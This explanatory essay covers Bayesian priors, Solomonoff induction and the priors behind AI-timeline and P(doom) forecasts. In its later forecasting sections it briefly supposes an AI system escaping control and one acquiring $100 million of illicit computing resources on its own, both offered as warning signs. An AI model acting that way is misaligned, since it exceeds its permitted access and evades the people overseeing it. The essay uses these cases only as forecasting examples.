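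Any approximation loses something important, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every prior a computer can calculate gives probability zero to some endless sequence that a computer can produce. The computer builds this sequence by calculating the prior's forecast at each step and choosing the colour with the lower probability, or red in a tie. Against the rule of succession, this produces RWRWRW…, and against the reversed rule it produces red for ever. Each chosen colour has a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence shrinks towards zero as it gets longer. Solomonoff's prior avoids this only because no computer can calculate the forecasts needed to build a sequence against it.

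### The choice of universal computer

A program that is short on one universal computer may be long on another, so each computer gives a different prior. The main reply is the invariance theorem, which limits the difference. Suppose a program of c bits lets computer U run programs written for computer V. This c is the translation cost. Putting the translator in front of a program for V makes a program for U that is c bits longer, so for every sequence x,

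P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × P_V(x)

If translating a program from V to U adds 10 bits, U's probability for a sequence can be lower than V's by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024. Something that starts with a probability of 1/2 on V could start as low as 1/2,048 on U. For prediction, evidence can make up the difference fairly quickly. If one hypothesis predicts ten balls with certainty and another gives each a 1/2 chance, seeing those balls shifts the odds toward the first by the same factor of 1,024. In the alternating example, the limit on bad forecasts would rise from 20 to 30.

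However, the theorem sets no upper limit on c. Neth describes a "gruesome" computer on which "ten zeros, then ones for ever" has a shorter program than "zeros for ever". After ten zeros, someone using that computer's prior might expect a one. Neth accepts that all Solomonoff priors almost surely agree eventually, but points out that this does not help anyone decide what to predict from the data they actually have.

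Averaging over all universal computers replaces the choice of computer with a choice of weights. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any such average is itself equivalent to a Solomonoff prior on some computer, so averaging does not avoid the choice.

The problem is worse for a reasoner that also acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to a world in which departing from some fixed policy ends all reward permanently. As long as the agent follows the policy, that world looks identical to an ordinary one. The agent will not depart from the policy while the reward it expects from following it stays above a small threshold, so it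 never learns that departing would not end its reward. It might, for instance, keep predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

This takes only a small translation overhead. With a threshold of 1/1,024 of the maximum reward, Leike and Hutter show that ordinary programs need at most 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic computer. Someone drawing balls from an urn sees the next ball whatever they predicted, so they get evidence against a bad forecast. AIXI's actions affect what it observes, so it can avoid the evidence that would correct it.

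*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration eases the problem. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed this way would have to take actions that it predicted were very likely to be harmful or dangerous. They also report a failed attempt to identify a natural universal computer by how easily such machines can simulate one another. Requiring that a short program be able to translate between the chosen computer and a reference computer does not help either, since someone must choose the reference.

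Neth's 2022 paper argues that the standard replies to the two objections conflict. Solomonoff priors converge because none of them rules out a sequence that another allows. Computable approximations do rule sequences out, and different approximations can rule out different ones, so two people using different approximations could see the same data forever and never agree. A defender might reply that the approximation is only a tool for calculating and the true prior is still Solomonoff's, but Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have a prior it cannot calculate. That doubt seems right for any claim about what a real machine will learn, although Solomonoff's prior can still serve as a standard for comparing machines.

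### Objective and subjective Bayesians

Bayesians disagree about whether there is a correct prior. Objective Bayesians, whom Lopez-Wild describes in *Testing for Priors*, want rules for choosing a prior beyond the laws of probability. Jaynes, who was one of them, held that people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. His method was to write down what you know as constraints, then choose the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them. If you know that an urn holds five red and five white balls, this gives the prior for the five-five urn. If you impose no constraints, it gives the prior that never learns. The constraints must therefore supply whatever makes learning possible.

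Subjective Bayesians, such as Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti, require only that beliefs obey the laws of probability. They never expected everyone to share a prior, so the failure to find a natural universal computer does not trouble them. Neth says that on this view, people who expect grue emeralds just "roll in a different way". The drawback is that a subjective Bayesian cannot call the reversed rule a mistake.

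Lopez-Wild is sympathetic to the subjective view but points out that people often do not know which prior matches their beliefs, especially when it has infinitely many parameters. Lopez-Wild proposes starting with data that would surprise you. For an odd-looking coin, you might list long runs of heads and strictly alternating tosses, and write a procedure that keeps extending the list. Lopez-Wild proves that at least one computable prior always treats the listed sequences as untypical. Usually many priors do, so you still have to choose among them.

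Belot considers a compromise in which any prior is acceptable if enough evidence would correct it. This would rule out certainty that a coin is fair and allow the rule of succession. But Belot shows that for some problems no method can guarantee convergence on the truth, so the test cannot always identify a good prior.

Yudkowsky takes a position between the camps. He agrees that every probability depends on some mind's prior, but denies that all priors are equally good. We judge other priors using the one we have, and by that standard most of them are probably wrong. Schwarz reaches a similar view by asking why a rational prior should not give probability 1 to every truth. Such a prior would reflect knowledge rather than rationality, because it would mislead anyone who held it if the facts had been different. A rational prior should lead to the truth across the ways things could easily have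 turned out, but Schwarz concedes that "easily" means "probably, according to our own prior". When a commenter pressed the point, Schwarz called the position peculiar and said a better one would be welcome.

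## Judging the priors behind AI timelines and AI-risk estimates

AI forecasters usually publish a single number, such as an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036. You can't infer from such a number how the forecaster would respond to new evidence, just as you can't from the 50% chance that the fourth ball is red. Yudkowsky's 2007 post does not mention AI forecasts, but you can ask what learning rule lies behind any forecast.

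### Counting the years without AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) sets out such a rule in full. Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

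The simplest version treats each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial that could have produced AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Under the rule of succession, the chance that the next year would also fail was 65/66. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 would fail was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

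Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Sixty-four years without success reduce that early optimism but do not remove it. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

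Davidson's replacement has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the forecast. These are imaginary successes that you add to the record before counting real ones. The fewer you add, the faster the forecast falls.
- The start date determines when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition can be a year, a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or a given increase in the computing power used to develop AI.

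The rule of succession has a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. If you keep the one virtual success but lower the first-trial probability to 1/N, the yearly chances multiply to give a simple formula:

P(no AGI in the first n years) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

The table applies the formula to the plain rule and to the range that Davidson favoured, from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 10 years | No AGI in the first 64 years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
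|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (plain rule) | 91% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 82% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 94% | 1.5% |

The third column gives the joint probability of the actual history. Under the plain rule, that probability was 1/65. Someone who began with equal confidence in the plain rule and the 1/300 version would have given the plain rule about 2% of the weight by 2020.

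The two versions also update at different speeds. After another 64 years of failure, the plain rule's forecast for the following 16 years would fall from 20% to 11%. The 1/300 version's forecast would fall only from 4.2% to 3.6%, because it started with a low probability of quick success. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Within this framework, a forecast much below 5% must come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

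Davidson's overall estimate is a mixture, like the mixture of three urns. It gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusts the weights for the failures up to 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. Counting trials by researchers or computing power raises the estimate, because both were growing fast and so each year contained more trials. Davidson says he chose the weights by intuition.

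The calendar-year version updates only on whether another year has passed without AGI. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the 1/300 version now gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. Over the same six years, AI systems became far more capable, and many forecasters moved their dates much closer. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how near AGI was, and meant the result as a starting point to combine with that evidence. Quoting the 8% as a current forecast leaves that evidence out.

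### Whether doubt should push the date back

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a report from Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. In 2020 the report's median date for such a system was 2050. Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that AI would use computing power so differently from a brain that the comparison was useless. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

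Humbali, one of the invented characters, argues more generally that Yudkowsky's forecast has lower entropy than Open Philanthropy's because it puts more probability on each of the next few decades. Humbali says that anyone who admits they might be wrong should move towards maximum entropy, and therefore towards a later date.

Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It has far higher entropy than Humbali's, yet it implies roughly 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next 1,000 years. Humbali has to agree that this would be overconfident.

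The dialogue suggests that someone might reach the 50,000-year figure by noting that humans have gone that long without building AGI. If you count each of those years as a failed trial, the rule of succession gives a 98% chance of no AGI in the next 1,000 years. The same rule gave Davidson a 20% chance of AGI in 16 years, and only the start date differs. Ignorance alone doesn't require either forecast, so a forecaster who feels unsure has no neutral date to move towards.

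One commenter on the dialogue said that if you distrust a calculation, you should look for the likely error, and if you discard it, you return to your prior. That prior should favour simple hypotheses rather than maximise entropy. The commenter thought people more often go wrong by failing to consider the right hypothesis. They can ask what the hypotheses they missed are likely to have in common, and this may move the estimated date earlier or later.

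The character who represents Open Philanthropy has a better objection than Humbali's: "A Bayesian needs a probability distribution from somewhere, right?" Yudkowsky answers that widening a worthless model's error bars does not make it useful. He concedes that anyone who makes plans is implicitly using some distribution, and that his own behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. He writes that a wise Bayesian will admit that such probabilities "are, in a sense, intuitive" and will not expect them to be very good.

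This is a weak position by the standard of Yudkowsky's 2007 post, because he gives neither a median nor a way to work out how new evidence would change it. Cotra's model at least shows how its date would change if computing became cheaper or algorithms improved faster.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. He said it estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would use the methods of 2020. Someone might well have succeeded by then, by that route or a cheaper one, so Karnofsky treated the date as a soft upper limit. This answers the complaint about new methods only if the expensive route would work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted.

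Karnofsky also said that people drew very different conclusions from the report. His own median was about 40 years away, partly because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. Several people he knew read the same analysis and settled on 15 years or less. He added that the report gave people who expected AGI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. Readers started with different priors, so they arrived at different dates from the same calculation.

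### Evidence that leaves the probability of doom unchanged

The 2026 LessWrong post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the most direct use of prior theory against AI-risk estimates. It calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework reaches about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and keep measuring them. The post argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), is not canonical.

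The argument treats each framework as a programming language. As with the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis gets more weight if its program is shorter. Suppose that one group of models gives doom a 90% chance and another gives it 5%. In one language, the high-risk models are 10 bits shorter, so they get 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. The total probability of doom is then

(1,024 × 90% + 1 × 5%)/1,025 = 89.9%

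In another language, the low-risk models are 10 bits shorter, and the total is 5.1%. If both groups of models predict every observation equally well, each observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so neither total changes.

The length of the translators between the languages limits this disagreement, but not by much. The example requires only that the two translators, one in each direction, total at least 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text.

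Evidence that separates the two groups would change the estimates quickly, since 20 bits in favour of the low-risk models would bring the first total down to 5.1% as well. The question is therefore whether such evidence exists. The post's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched assumes that both groups predict those years equally well. A model that puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 90% puts the chance of survival until then at 10%, while the low-risk model puts it at 95%. Survival would favour the low-risk model by 9.5 to 1, but this evidence would arrive too late for the forecast to be useful.

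One commenter thought that there is already plenty of useful evidence. People who argue about AI doom rely on beliefs about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and everyday facts are relevant to all of these. An ideal reasoner could use those facts to settle the question, even by simulating a million civilisations as they built superintelligence.

The post's author replied that a large amount of data helps only if rival hypotheses predict it differently. Two complete models can fit everything about the present and still make different predictions about what advanced AI will do, and unlimited computing power cannot supply the observations needed to choose between them. The reply is logically correct, but the post assumes that the surviving models fit the present equally well, and the commenter argued that many may not.

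The author also expects some evidence to move people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws. One person may conclude that AI is escaping control, while another expects the scare to bring regulation and lower the risk. They disagree about what the event indicates, as the two doctors did about a positive mammogram, and a P(doom) figure alone does not show that disagreement.

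A further difficulty is that some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. A program that sorts simulated futures into doom and not-doom has to stop each simulation at some point, so it will misclassify some of them. This objection does not apply to a narrower event with a deadline, such as human extinction by 2100.

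The author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on warning signs and on which way each sign should move everyone's estimate. One suggested sign is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If such a sign had a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 under the high-risk models and a 6% chance under the low-risk models, its appearance would multiply the odds in favor of the high-risk models by ten. Three independent signs of that strength would almost cancel a 10-bit difference in the priors. If one of them failed to appear by 2030, that would divide the odds by only about 2.4.

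### Whether to give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, with a trusted theory, or with both, as in asteroid forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for extinction from AI, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. They argue that past technological revolutions and animal extinctions are weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

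Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates mostly reflect the priors people arrived with.

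A good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because ordinary scoring barely detects errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, something like a hundred thousand might be enough, which is still far more than anyone's record contains.

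One response is to replace the single number with a range. In this approach, called imprecise probability, a reasoner holds a set of priors, updates each one by Bayes' rule and reports the range of results. In 1956, for example, Davidson's favoured first-trial probabilities would have given a 1.6% to 14% chance of AGI within 16 years. After 64 failures, the evidence has narrowed the range for the next 16 years to 1.5% to 9%. In the example with two programming languages, the range stays at 5% to 90% for as long as both groups of models predict equally well. A range therefore shows whether the evidence is resolving the disagreement, which an average of the two figures would hide.

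Ranges also separate ignorance from confident disbelief. Someone who knows nothing about AGI and spreads probability evenly over 100,000 years gives it a 0.1% chance of arriving in the next century. Someone with excellent evidence against AGI in that period might give the same figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers use tools that distinguish the two. It introduces two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that does not contradict it. If 5% of the evidence supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen, 60% contradicts it and the rest is neutral, belief is 5% and plausibility is 40%. With no evidence, belief is 0% and plausibility is 100%.

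However, a range may not be enough to make a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 20%, someone whose range is 5% to 90% can't decide without a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. The best argument for giving a number anyway is that whoever accepts or refuses the precaution acts as if the risk were on one side of 20%. People who decline to estimate a risk often end up treating it as zero, and others can at least criticize a stated guess.

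The argument works well for someone making their own decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to that. But a government has to justify its policies to the people they burden, and "this is how I would bet" is a poor justification. The public may also misunderstand the number. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that the chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century was 50/50. Viewers would naturally take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, but it measures one person's degree of belief.

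Forecasters could make such numbers more useful by also giving the probability they would assign if a particular warning sign appeared and the probability they would assign if it did not. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe could say that the figure would rise to 34% if an agreed sign appeared by 2030 and fall to 4% if it did not. These figures are consistent only if the forecaster gives the sign a 20% chance of appearing, since 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%. A critic could then dispute the 20% or the 34% separately, and in 2030 everyone would know how the forecaster had promised to revise the estimate.
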